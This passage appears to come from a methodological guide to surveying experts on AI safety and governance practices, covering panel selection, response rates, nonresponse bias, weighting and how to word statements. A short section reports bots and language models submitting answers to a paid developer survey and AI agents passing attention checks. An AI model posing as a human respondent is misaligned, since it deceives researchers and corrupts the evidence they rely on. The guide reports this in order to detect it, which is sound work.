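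An employee may not want her manager to know that she thinks the company should pause a project, or she may feel obliged to endorse a practice that the company has praised in public. None of the five teams measured how strong such pressures are. In interviews by Bo and colleagues, several university researchers described a loosely similar pressure from supervisors who discouraged studies with human participants. One doctoral student planned to slip the topics they cared about into a thesis that looked like conventional AI research.

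Researchers can lower the pressure by inviting individuals directly, since a company asked to nominate someone will probably choose a person who gives its official view. They can also keep the ratings anonymous and ask people to answer in a personal capacity.

Naming panellists, however, lets readers judge who was on the panel, and the credit may persuade busy people to take part. Most teams have therefore kept ratings anonymous while letting respondents appear on a public list. In the thresholds survey, 54 of 166 people agreed to be listed, a much smaller share than in 2023. Saeri and colleagues went further by making many of their panellists co-authors. This is generous credit for completing a long questionnaire, but it also gives those panellists a stake in the paper's reception.

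Complete anonymity also makes responses harder to check. O'Brien and colleagues could not confirm whether respondents favoured their own research areas, and they thought that some invitees might have forwarded the survey to people not on the list. A single-use link would prevent most forwarding. The link can include a code for sector, region and route, but no name. Researchers should merge any code that fits fewer than about five people, because a code such as "aviation regulator, Japan" may identify the respondent.

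### Did the 2023 panel lean towards the safety-minded?

Two anonymous reviewers evaluated the 2023 survey for The Unjournal, which mostly covers economics and quantitative social science. Pacchiardi and Reinstein, who managed the evaluations, disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second one.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first reviewer's main criticism of the panel is that it may have over-represented safety-minded people, who would be readier to endorse strict practices whatever the evidence. The reviewer considered this especially important because over 40% of respondents were affiliated with AGI labs. Although companies have reasons to resist strict rules, these respondents were probably not typical employees, because Schuett and colleagues had looked mainly for people with a record in AGI safety and governance.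 The second reviewer raised the related problem that some statements were based on what labs already did or planned, and lab staff could be expected to agree with those.

Schuett and colleagues defend their panel on the grounds that their 92 names covered much of a small field. This defence supports claims about majority support better than it supports exact percentages. Suppose the field had 150 leading experts, so that the survey has no answers from 99 of them. Fifty of the 51 respondents supported third-party audits, so a majority of the field would support them if just 26 of the other 99 agreed. Majority support is therefore fairly safe, but the figure of 98% is much less certain, because support in the field would be only 67% if 50 of the 99 agreed.

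The defence does not help if the bias comes from who enters the field. People who choose to work on AGI safety presumably think that AGI is dangerous, so even a survey that reached every one of them would mostly record the views of people who think so. The 2023 results are good evidence about what specialists in AGI safety and governance believed, but much weaker evidence about what safety engineers, product managers or sceptics of AI risk would say. The fair test is to put the same statements to those groups, and The Unjournal has called for a follow-up survey with more careful sample selection.

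### A worked frame for 120 invitations

Suppose a team wants to know which of 40 safety practices frontier developers should follow. It accepts anyone with two years of relevant work on AI, three substantial contributions on AI risk, or five years of running audits, investigations or safety programmes in another high-risk industry. It could divide its invitations like this:

| Group | Invitations | Reason |
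|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 26 | They know what is feasible. Half work on safety or policy, and half in training, product, security or legal teams. |
| Universities | 20 | They know the research and can criticise companies more freely. At least eight work outside computer science. |
| Other safety-critical industries | 16 | They have seen audits and incident reporting succeed and fail. |
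| Nonprofits and think tanks | 14 | They follow company conduct and harm to the public. Some work on discrimination, others on catastrophic risk. |
| Governments and standards bodies | 14 | They would have to write and enforce the rules. Nobody on the 2023 panel gave government as a sector. |
| Independent evaluators and auditors | 10 | They know what tests can find, but many would gain from mandatory audits. |
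| Held back | 20 | The team sends these after two weeks to the groups with the fewest answers. |

The first 100 invitations must also meet several quotas. No more than five go to staff at any one developer, because in 2023 a third of the respondents who gave their names worked at Google DeepMind. At least 35 go to people outside Europe and North America, well above the 21% in the risk Delphi. At least 15 go to people who have publicly doubted the case for strict AI safety rules, the quota that most directly addresses the Unjournal objection. No more than 30 go to people the team knows personally.

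These numbers are judgements, and another team could defend different ones. A survey about protecting models from theft, for example, would need more security engineers and fewer academics.

Filling the quota of invitations to developers' staff also doesn't guarantee enough responses. If they reply at the rate industry did in the mitigations survey, about 12%, 26 invitations will produce three responses, and using the whole reserve on developers will add only two more. At the overall response rate of the 2023 survey, the same 26 invitations would produce 14. The team should therefore decide before the survey starts how many developer responses, perhaps eight, it needs to report a separate result for developers.

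## Response rates and the experts who do not answer

Suppose a team sends the 120 invitations. Forty-eight people rate every statement, 10 stop partway, 56 decline or never reply, and six have email addresses that no longer work. The team could report a response rate anywhere from 40% to 51%, depending on whether it counts the 10 partial answers as responses and the six dead addresses as invitations. The rate matters because people who don't answer may hold different views from those who do, and the more of them there are, the more their views could change the result.

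### What counts as a response

Many survey researchers take their definitions from *Standard Definitions* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). AAPOR sorts everyone on a survey's contact list into four categories: people who answered, eligible people who did not, people whose eligibility is unknown, and people who are not eligible.

AAPOR defines six versions of the response rate (the share of eligible people who answered). They differ in whether they count partial answers and in how they treat cases whose eligibility is uncertain. Dutwin and Buskirk (2016), in *October 4 Webinar Handouts for participants*, multiply the number of uncertain cases by e, the estimated share of them that are eligible. The table treats the six dead addresses as uncertain and shows the response rate if all, half or none of them are counted as eligible.

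| Dead addresses counted | Complete answers only | Complete and partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| All six (e = 1) | 48/120 = 40.0% | 58/120 = 48.3% |
| Half (e = 0.5) | 48/117 = 41.0% | 58/117 = 49.6% |
| None (e = 0) | 48/114 = 42.1% | 58/114 = 50.9% |

AAPOR asks researchers to decide before a survey starts what counts as a complete response. In one of its examples, a complete response answers more than 80% of the questions and a partial one answers 50% to 80%. Anyone who answers less than 50% has broken off, which AAPOR classes as a type of refusal.

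By that rule, someone who rated only the 30 required statements in the 2023 practices survey gave a partial answer, because they rated 60% of the 50 statements. About 13 people skipped each optional statement. If they were always the same 13, only 38 of the 92 invited experts gave complete answers, and the strict response rate was 41%, compared with the published 55.4%. AAPOR also gives an example in which an answer is complete if it covers every essential question, and all 51 respondents would count under that rule. O'Brien and colleagues used an even looser rule, counting anyone who rated at least one of their 105 research areas, which was reasonable because their survey told people to skip areas they didn't know.

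Undeliverable email addresses noticeably affected the response rate of the largest survey discussed here. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals to predict how AI would develop. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023 and emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. The researchers excluded the failed addresses and reported that 2,778 of 18,459 people had answered, or 15%. Including the failed addresses lowers the rate to 13.8%. The lower figure is safer for a list of experts, because AAPOR counts undeliverable mail to a named person as a failure to find that person, and AI authors who change jobs still belong to the group being surveyed.

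A survey shared through an open link has no calculable response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the link. In the risk Delphi, 163 of the 826 people the team could track answered, a response rate of 19.7%. Dividing all 272 panellists by 826 would give a meaningless 33%, because the other panellists came through untracked channels.

### Response rates in surveys of AI experts

| Survey | Answered | Invited | Rate |
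|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 practices survey | 51 | 92 | 55.4% |
| Thresholds survey, anyone who took part | 166 | 379 | 43.8% |
| Thresholds survey, last question | 112–114 | 379 | about 30% |
| Mitigations survey | 76 | 303 | 25.1% |
| Risk Delphi, tracked invitations | 163 | 826 | 19.7% |
| AI Impacts survey, working addresses | 2,778 | 18,459 | 15.0% |
| Research-priorities survey | 53 | 515 | 10.3% |

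O'Brien and colleagues report a response rate of 10.6% for the research-priorities survey, but 53 responses to 515 invitations is 10.3%. The reported rate would be correct for 500 invitations, so they may have excluded 15 dead addresses, but they don't say so.

The flow chart for the thresholds survey by Schuett and colleagues shows 166 participants, but splits them into 116 who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171. They don't explain the extra five. The figures for gender, sector and country all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 116 (for example, 75 men, 31 women and 10 who preferred not to say), so 116 is probably right and 55 is most likely a slip for 50.

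A normal response rate is hard to define. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26% and longer invitation lists tended to bring lower rates. For a list of over 20,000 people, that analysis suggests a rate of about 10%. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put the average for online surveys at about 44%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had 111 answers from 1,090 AI experts, or 10%. A team can defend almost any rate by choosing a suitable comparison, so it is more useful to estimate how much the people who did not answer could change the result.

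### How far the missing experts could change a result

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. For a single statement, it has a simple formula:

bias = share who did not answer × (agreement among respondents − agreement among nonrespondents)

This follows because agreement on the whole list is the average of agreement in the two groups, weighted by their size. There is no bias if everybody answers, which makes the first term zero, or if the two groups agree equally often, which makes the second term zero however few people answer.

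In the 2023 survey, 50 of 51 respondents (98%) agreed that labs should commission third-party audits, and 41 of the 92 invited experts (44.6%) did not answer. If 70% of those 41 would have agreed, the nonresponse bias would be 0.446 × (98 − 70), or about 12 percentage points, and agreement across all 92 experts would be about 86%.

Nobody knows how many of the 41 experts who did not respond supported audits. If none did, support across the list would be 50/92, or 54%. If all did, it would be 91/92, or 99%. A majority of the list therefore supported audits whatever the nonrespondents thought, assuming that respondents answered sincerely.

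Few results are that secure. A majority is guaranteed only if more than half of everyone invited answered in support. In the 2023 survey, that required at least 47 of the 51 respondents. The average practice had about 43, or 47% of those invited. At a response rate of 25%, even unanimous respondents could not guarantee a majority. If 98% of them agreed, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 24% to 99%.

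A team with a low response rate can still calculate how many nonrespondents would have to agree for a measure to have the support of a majority of everyone invited. In the mitigations survey, agreement on third-party audits ranged from 62% to 87% of the 76 respondents, depending on the type of risk. A majority of the 303 people invited is 152. At 87%, about 66 respondents agreed, so 86 of the 227 nonrespondents, or 38%, would have had to agree as well. At 62%, that share rises to 46%. Readers can then judge whether that much support among nonrespondents is plausible.

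The extreme bounds assume that everyone who did not answer thinks alike, which is unlikely. A more realistic assumption is that supporters of a practice are k times as likely to answer as everyone else. If a share s of the respondents agrees, support on the full list is then s / (s + k(1 − s)). Moderate bias of this kind barely changes near-unanimous results but can easily reverse narrow majorities. For audits in 2023, k = 3 lowers support from 98% to 94%. (The scenario above, in which 70% of the missing experts agree, requires supporters to be about eight times as likely to answer.) But 57% of respondents agreed that labs should avoid jumps in capability, and k = 2 is enough to lower that to 40%.

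### Who answered the mitigations survey

Converting the percentages that Uuk and colleagues published into people gives a response rate for each group:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Nonprofits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Other sectors | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| Junior | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| Mid-level | 167 | 43 | 26% |
| Senior | 100 | 19 | 19% |
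| Living in the US | 164 | 31 | 19% |
| Living in the UK | 47 | 17 | 36% |

Industry staff answered less than half as often as nonprofit staff. Uuk and colleagues suggest that academics and nonprofit staff may be more concerned about AI risks. Response rates differed nearly as much by seniority and country, and those gaps could matter just as much, for instance if senior people have seen more regulations fail. Some of the seniority gap may come from classification, since people the team listed as senior may have called themselves mid-level.

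Surveys commonly correct for uneven response rates by weighting answers, which gives underrepresented groups more influence. Each respondent's weight is their sector's share of the invitations divided by its share of the answers. For industry, this is 17.2%/7.9%, or about 2.2. The weights for academics and nonprofit staff are about 0.92 and 0.86.

Suppose 25 of the 31 academics, 27 of the 30 nonprofit staff, three of the six industry staff and seven of the nine others agree with a statement. Unweighted agreement is 62/76, or 82%. Multiplying each group's agreement rate by its share of the invitations and adding the results gives a weighted figure of 78%.

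That figure depends heavily on six people. If one of them changed their answer, the weighted result would move by almost three percentage points, about twice as much as the unweighted one. Even if the six were a random draw from industry, three out of six would be compatible with true industry support of about 12% to 88%, which would put the weighted result between 72% and 85%.

Weighting also assumes that the six who answered think like the 46 in industry who did not. The six may well have answered because they care about AI safety. If so, weighting more than doubles the influence of people who don't represent their sector. A team in this position should publish both the weighted and unweighted figures and say that it has learned little about industry.

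### The dispute over the AI Impacts response rate

According to AAPOR, a survey's response rate alone cannot establish whether the survey contains nonresponse error, or how much. The best-known evidence is *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva. It combined 59 studies that could measure nonresponse bias, for example by using official records that covered the people who had not answered. Response rates predicted bias poorly, and much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey.

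Nonresponse can bias the results for some statements more than others. A survey has one response rate, but the difference between respondents and nonrespondents varies from one statement to the next. For example, people who distrust government might be less likely to answer a survey on AI safety rules. Their absence would inflate measured support for notifying a state actor before deployment but hardly affect support for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

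The AI Impacts survey prompted a long debate about response rates. Its respondents gave a median probability of at least 5% that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Critics replied that a 15% response rate left too much room for bias, since researchers who don't worry about AI had less reason to take part. They also noted that some medical journals generally expect survey response rates of at least 60%.

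Grace, in *FAQ*, her 2025 defence of the survey, offered several kinds of evidence:

- The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.
- Only about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.
- Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.
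- The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The last point is the most persuasive, because people who had barely thought about the subject probably didn't take part to promote a view on it. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to explain the median. The point is weaker evidence about sceptics who ignored the email. Exact percentages are also more sensitive than the median to who responds. If 40% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share among those invited is 31%. If they were three times as likely to answer, it is 18%.

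Teams that survey experts about safety practices can't fully rely on this defence. The field is small, and many of the people invited know the researchers and can guess their views. Ethics rules and courtesy also require the invitation to give some idea of the subject. These teams need higher response rates than AI Impacts did, or some direct evidence about the people who didn't respond.

### Getting people to answer and finish

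Reminders seem to raise response rates. When Grace tested different invitations in 2022, 8% to 9% of people answered, and the rate rose to about 17% after several reminders. In 2023 her team announced the survey in advance and then sent most people an invitation and four reminders within nine days. O'Brien and colleagues sent their first invitations on 21 December and their first reminder on 7 January, and this timing probably reduced the number of answers. Schuett and colleagues extended the deadline of the thresholds survey three times.

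Grace and colleagues also tested payment by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment answered at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. Paying thousands of respondents is expensive, but paying all 51 people in the 2023 practices survey $50 each would have cost $2,550. Payment also attracts people who don't much care about the subject, which usefully weakens the link between having strong opinions and answering. Some government and company staff can't accept money, so a donation is a sensible alternative.

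Long questionnaires cause a different problem. The thresholds survey had 98 statements under 13 questions, all optional, and the number of ratings fell steadily:

| Question | Ratings per statement |
|---|---|
| 1. Qualities thresholds should have | 158–161 |
| 3. Roles of different thresholds | 137–139 |
| 5. Who should set thresholds | 126–128 |
| 7. How many thresholds there should be | 114–120 |
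| 13. How thresholds should change over time | 112–114 |

Most people who dropped out did so in the first half of the survey. The questions rating accredited and unaccredited auditors came near the end, so only about 30% of the people invited answered them. Those who stayed may also like thresholds more than those who dropped out, which makes it risky to compare early results with late ones. A simple check is to recalculate the early results using only people who finished. If 90% of all respondents but 97% of finishers agreed with an early statement, the late results are probably too favourable.

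Giving each person fewer statements avoids much of this. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned most questions to only some respondents, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. A team with 40 practices and 60 respondents could show each person 20 random practices and get about 30 ratings for each practice. If the team needs all 60 ratings per practice, it can at least show the statements in random order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

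Researchers can also look for bias by comparing early and late respondents, assuming that people who needed several reminders resemble those who never answered. Suppose 27 of the first 30 respondents agree with a practice (90%), but only 16 of the 21 who needed a reminder do (76%). If the trend continued, about 62% of the nonrespondents would agree. But in groups this small, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points, and late respondents may just have been busier than early ones.

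A short follow-up is more informative. The team could send the 41 nonrespondents five of the most important statements and promise that answering will take two minutes. If 15 of them reply and 12 agree with third-party audits, guaranteed support among the 92 experts on the list rises from 54% to 62/92, or 67%.

### AI-written answers and simulated experts

A high response rate is worth little if some of the answers don't come from experts. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed software developers about AI coding agents and offered $6 for a valid response. They recruited through social media posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform that supplies survey participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, including only 124 of the 492 that came through social media and referrals.

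Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models, and 43 submissions were duplicates. The researchers removed another 251 submissions that were completed in under 13 minutes, a cut-off that probably excluded some honest fast readers. One answer they rejected by hand began with "A strong survey response would be:". They warn that AI agents can pass attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch careless respondents.

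Even with single-use links, an invited expert can have an AI assistant fill in the questionnaire. Researchers can ask respondents not to do this, ask them at the end whether they did, and keep the survey short enough that delegating it saves little time. They could also phone a few respondents to discuss their ratings.

Some researchers have considered using AI models to stand in for experts who don't answer. Giarimpampa and colleagues tested this with six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Six models each played all six people, based on details such as role, experience and industry, and repeated the survey ten times. The human experts disagreed a good deal, while the simulated ones tended to give moderate, generic answers that matched the humans' answers poorly.

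The models also failed to follow changes in a series of industry surveys between 2017 and 2025. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated experts are useful for trying out a questionnaire and suggesting hypotheses, but cannot replace real experts. The test was very small, with only six people. The models, which included GPT-4o and two small Llama models, are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

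Better models might imitate known experts more closely, but simulating the experts who didn't answer is harder. A model can learn a prominent academic's views from her papers, but it has much less evidence about a product engineer who has never published a view on audits and didn't answer the survey. If a team replaced the 41 nonrespondents in the 2023 survey with simulated experts who answered like the 51 real respondents, agreement would stay at 98% and the response rate would appear to be 100%. The possible error of 12 points would remain, but readers would have no sign of it.

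## Writing statements that experts can agree or disagree with

A useful statement is precise enough that an informed person could reasonably disagree with it. Suppose every expert invited to a survey responds, and all of them agree that developers should take "appropriate" precautions. One expert is thinking of a filter on the chatbot's answers, and another of keeping the model off the internet altogether. A standards body could not write a requirement from that result.

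### Collecting practices and deciding which to keep

Drafting starts with a long list of candidate practices from company policies, laws, research papers, incident reports and conversations with specialists. The team should record the source of each one, since practices from some sources may be easier to endorse than others.

The second Unjournal reviewer made this point about the 2023 practices survey, whose statements came partly from the labs' own practices and plans. To address this, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) proposes a written rule for including and excluding statements, so that readers can see why each was included.

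Support from lab staff alone can't explain the highest scores. Fifty of the 51 respondents supported third-party audits, which OpenAI was planning at the time. Since 26 of the 51 reported no lab affiliation, at least 25 of those 26 must have agreed. But the source of a statement can still affect how much agreement it gets. A practice that a company adopts voluntarily is probably one it can manage without much difficulty, so a list of such practices will contain few that anyone has a strong reason to oppose. Schuett and colleagues give examples from three of their four sources but do not label all 50 statements, so readers cannot check whether the labs' own practices scored higher. A future team could publish the labels and report separate results for practices that developers follow, practices they have promised and practices that only outsiders have proposed.

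O'Brien and colleagues used two inclusion rules for the research-priorities survey. A research area had to be technical, and it had to concern the model itself or its immediate surroundings, such as hardware, monitoring tools and access controls. Readers can check most items against these rules fairly easily.

Uuk and colleagues used eight criteria for the mitigations survey. They asked whether a measure:

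- addresses a key driver of large-scale risk
- has a plausible connection to reducing that risk
- has support from experts who recommended it for similar risks
- fits standard practice in risk management
- has worked in related fields
- targets a bottleneck or weak point in risk management
- is neither too general nor too specific
- is in use at some companies but not all

They do not say how many of these criteria a measure had to meet. Some of the criteria are close to the question they later put to the panel. If a team picks measures that plausibly reduce a risk and that experts have already recommended, a panel of experts will probably say that they reduce the risk. The last criterion is also open to the Unjournal objection, because it favours what companies already do.

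A team writing 40 statements could include a practice if a developer can carry it out, at least one published source proposes it, and an inspector could tell whether the developer had done it. The team could also reserve ten statements for practices that no major developer follows.

### One obligation per statement

One statement in the 2023 survey was that labs should report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other labs. This combines four obligations, because it covers two kinds of event and two kinds of recipient. An expert who thinks labs should report accidents to state actors, but not near misses to other labs, cannot answer accurately.

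Agreement probably depends on who is notified, since notice before deployment scored 0.90 when given to a state actor and only 0.44 when given to other labs. The incident-reporting statement had a mean of about 1.7, but we can't tell whether respondents would also have distinguished between recipients there.

Including a reason in a statement also makes the answers ambiguous. In the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed that exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block a release, since current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. The mean was 0. Someone who disagreed might have trusted the methods, or distrusted them but wanted a strict rule anyway. Another statement, that the lack of reliable methods makes such thresholds hard to set and evaluate, had a mean of 1.23, so most respondents seem to have accepted the reason but not the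 conclusion. It is safer to put the reason and the conclusion in separate statements.

### The parts of a usable statement

A usable statement makes clear who acts, what they do, when, above what level of capability, at what cost and with what exceptions. The 2023 statement on third-party audits covers about half of this:

| Part | 2023 statement | A more precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | AGI labs | Any company that trains a model above the capability level below |
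| What they do | Commission third-party model audits | Pay an accredited auditor, who does no other work for the company, to test for dangerous capabilities |
| When | Before deployment, with no starting date | Before any release outside the company, from January 2028 |
| Capability level | "Powerful models" | Models that can complete hacking tasks that take a specialist a full day |
| Cost | Not stated | Even if the audit delays the release by six weeks |
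| Exceptions | None | Urgent security fixes to a model that has already passed |

The capability level is usually the hardest part to write. Fifteen of the 50 statements in 2023 used the word "powerful", which the survey's introduction did not define. Uuk and colleagues specified in their introduction that their survey covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They also named likely examples, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

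Defining the limit once keeps every statement short, but a limit based on computation can go out of date. In the public consultation that accompanied the thresholds survey, 14 of the 45 participants raised this concern. A description of what a model can do should last longer, though experts may disagree about whether a particular model fits it.

Exceptions need to be worded as carefully as the main obligation. In 2023, the statement on publishing internal risk assessments included an exception for cases where publication would "unduly reveal proprietary information". If the company decides what counts as "unduly", an expert who wants full publication and one who wants almost none can both agree with the statement.

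### Faults in the 2023 wording

The most common fault is using a word that makes a statement almost impossible to oppose, as in the statements that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions and take "adequate" measures against espionage. Someone who thinks that hardly any restrictions are appropriate can still agree with the first statement. Nobody disagreed with it, and its mean score was 1.80. Three statements about particular ways to limit deployment had much lower means: 1.3 for releasing models in stages, 1.3 for not open-sourcing models without showing that doing so is safe, and 1.2 for offering models only through an interface.

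Schuett and colleagues suspected that those three scores were lower because the statements were too general, since the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances. Vague wording can therefore lower agreement as well as raise it. People readily accept a vague aim but may hesitate over a particular method if they don't know when it would apply.

No respondent disagreed that "a significant fraction" of lab employees should work on safety rather than capabilities. A company with 5% of its staff on safety and a critic who wants 50% could both endorse this. Asking for the minimum percentage would be better. If the median answer were 20% and half the answers fell between 10% and 35%, readers would learn what the panel wanted and how much its members differed.

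Words such as "can" and "may" do the same to factual claims. The claim that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds had one of the highest means in the thresholds survey, 1.54. Almost anyone would agree that this is possible. Readers would learn more if the survey asked how often it happens, or whether it has affected a particular company's thresholds.

The 2023 survey also had some faults that are easier to fix:

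- **A softer verb in one statement.** A company could "strongly consider" offering powerful models only through an interface, decide against it and still comply. Since the other statements lacked this softening, nobody can fairly compare their scores with this one. The fix is to write "should" throughout.
- **Unfamiliar examples.** The enterprise risk management statement named two frameworks that respondents may not have known. A similar statement on information security standards also named two examples, but it had a mean of 1.5 rather than 1.0 and about half as many "I don't know" answers. The team could have described the activity instead: "Developers should keep a company-wide list of risks, put a named manager in charge of each, and review it every three months."
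- **No date for action.** Researchers can add a date, or ask when the practice should start and offer "now", "within two years", "later" and "never".

### One statement at three levels of precision

Schuett and colleagues also asked whether labs should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The mean was about 1.6. The word "sufficiently" leaves it to each respondent to decide which capabilities would justify a pause. A team could write the statement in three ways:

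| Precision | Statement | What disagreement would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Developers should pause training if a model shows dangerous capabilities. | Whether experts reject pausing altogether, for instance because competitors would carry on |
| Medium | Developers should pause training if a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon, and resume only once safeguards are in place. | Whether this danger justifies a pause, and whether safeguards are a good enough reason to resume |
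| High | From January 2028, developers should pause training within 48 hours if an independent evaluator finds that novices using the model complete twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in task as novices using only the internet, even if the pause lasts three months. | Whether experts object to the test, the cut-off, the evaluator, the deadline or the delay |

Adding detail to a statement can make disagreement harder to interpret. A low score for the most detailed statement could reflect any of five objections, so the team should ask those who disagree which part they would change. Suppose 27 of 60 experts agree, and of the other 33, 20 object to the cut-off, eight to the evaluator and five to the length of the pause. A standards body would then know that the principle has support and that the test needs more work. If the team had asked only whether respondents agreed, it would have reported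 45% support and might have dropped the idea.

The least precise version is suitable when the aim is to decide which practices a field should discuss, as it roughly was in 2023, and the most precise version is suitable when a regulator has a draft rule. A team can use both in one survey if it keeps the detailed wording for the five or ten practices that matter most.

### Testing the wording

Authors are poor judges of their own wording, because they know what they meant. In a think-aloud interview, someone similar to the intended respondents completes the draft survey while saying what they are thinking. The interviewer then asks a few questions about each statement:

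- What would a developer have to do to comply with this?
- What did you take "powerful" to mean?
- Can you describe a sensible person who would disagree?

Six interviewees might all choose "somewhat agree" for a statement that developers should notify a state actor before deployment. If three explain that the company would send an email and the other three that it would wait for permission, they have given the same rating to two different policies. The team should then rewrite the statement and test it on new people. Six to eight interviews per round will often reveal the worst problems, especially if the interviewees come from different sectors. In a small field, it makes sense to interview colleagues of the likely panellists, so that the panellists themselves are kept for the survey.

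O'Brien and colleagues came fairly close to this. They discussed their list with about 15 experts over three weeks in late 2024 and tested the survey one-on-one with a small group in December. They then clarified the rating scales, the descriptions of the research areas and the introductory text.

Written comments from outside researchers can miss ambiguities that an interview would catch. Schuett and colleagues sought written comments on the thresholds survey, but later acknowledged that "future-proof" and "enforceable" were ambiguous. A future-proof threshold could be one that survives technical change or one that people update often. "Enforceable" could describe the threshold itself or imply a need for new legal powers. The questionnaire explained both words, but the researchers thought that respondents might still have read them differently. The statements containing these words were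 both among the five with the highest agreement. A plainer statement, such as "governments should review thresholds every year", would avoid the ambiguity of "future-proof".

A trial run can also catch simple mistakes. Uuk and colleagues' published list of 27 measures gives the same description for "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures". The description is about telling a regulator how the company makes important decisions, but a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. If respondents also saw this text, they may have rated the same thing twice under different names.

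### Cutting the list

Uuk and colleagues cut their list from 37 measures to 27 after a trial with 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in June 2024. The participants rated how well each measure would reduce large-scale risks over the next five years, then discussed the measures at a workshop. Comparing the two lists shows that the team dropped six measures, added two, and merged several others.

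Five of the original measures became one, called "risk-focused governance structures". It covers board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, ethics boards and a rule that more than one person must approve critical decisions. In the final survey, 59% to 79% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this package would reduce the risk. But ethics reviews and approval by two people were among the five lowest-rated measures in the trial. A regulator can't tell from the final result whether either contributes anything.

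The team dropped the other three low-rated measures: labels for AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes, and restrictions on users with a history of misuse. It also dropped a measure against large jumps in capability, one of the lowest-scoring practices in 2023. Removing unpopular measures shortens a survey but raises average agreement, because the panel doesn't rate the practices it would be most likely to reject.

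It is better to cut duplicates, statements that interviewees still misunderstand after two rewrites, and practices outside the survey's purpose. Statements that divided the trial group should usually stay. At 30 seconds each, 40 statements take 20 minutes, which is already a lot to ask of a busy expert.

### Telling respondents what to assume

When Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume a legal requirement, good execution and a competent regulator, they wanted ratings of the measures themselves rather than of current enforcement. Respondents rated each measure separately against disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious health risks, and harmful discrimination. The researchers picked out eight priority measures:

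| Measure | Agreement that it would reduce each risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51–78% |
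| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Separate ratings for each risk were useful because support for filtering differed by 33 percentage points between risks, which a single question about whether developers should use filters would have hidden. But rating 27 measures for four risks meant 108 ratings, plus requests for comments, and 29 people started the survey without finishing it.

The assumption of good enforcement probably made the results more favourable. Several respondents objected that a measure's effect would depend on the conditions they had been told to assume. The researchers also warned that respondents who agreed with a statement did not necessarily support adopting the measure, since they were not asked to weigh its costs. A team could ask about each important measure twice, once assuming good enforcement and once assuming companies act voluntarily. If 85% of experts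 expect audits to work in the first case and 40% in the second, much of their confidence in audits depends on enforcement.

Respondents could also choose "not feasible" instead of rating a measure's effectiveness if they thought the science was too immature to carry it out reliably. The highest share to do so was 9%, for identity checks on customers, followed by 8% for techniques that remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Uuk and colleagues counted everyone else as considering the measure feasible. That is a generous reading, because someone who thought identity checks would work well if they could be made reliable, but doubted that they could be, was able to report only one of those views. Separate questions about feasibility and effectiveness would have captured both.

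O'Brien and colleagues made their assumptions more concrete. They called a research area important if solving its main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They called it tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents rated both claims from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the two means to get a "promise" score.

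Forecasting new capabilities as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 for importance × 4.25 for tractability), although only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Tests for dangerous capabilities also scored well. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger and longer programmes. Access control might have ranked much higher if the question had specified $100 million over five years.

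Numbers therefore make the question clearer, but they also make some answers more likely. They can also leave other words vague: the $10 billion figure defines severe harm, but experts still have to decide whether a "significant" reduction in risk means 2% or 30%.

### Offering competing statements

The clearest disagreements in the thresholds survey came from statements that offered alternatives. When Schuett and colleagues asked who should set thresholds, respondents rated five answers:

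| Thresholds should be set by | Mean (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

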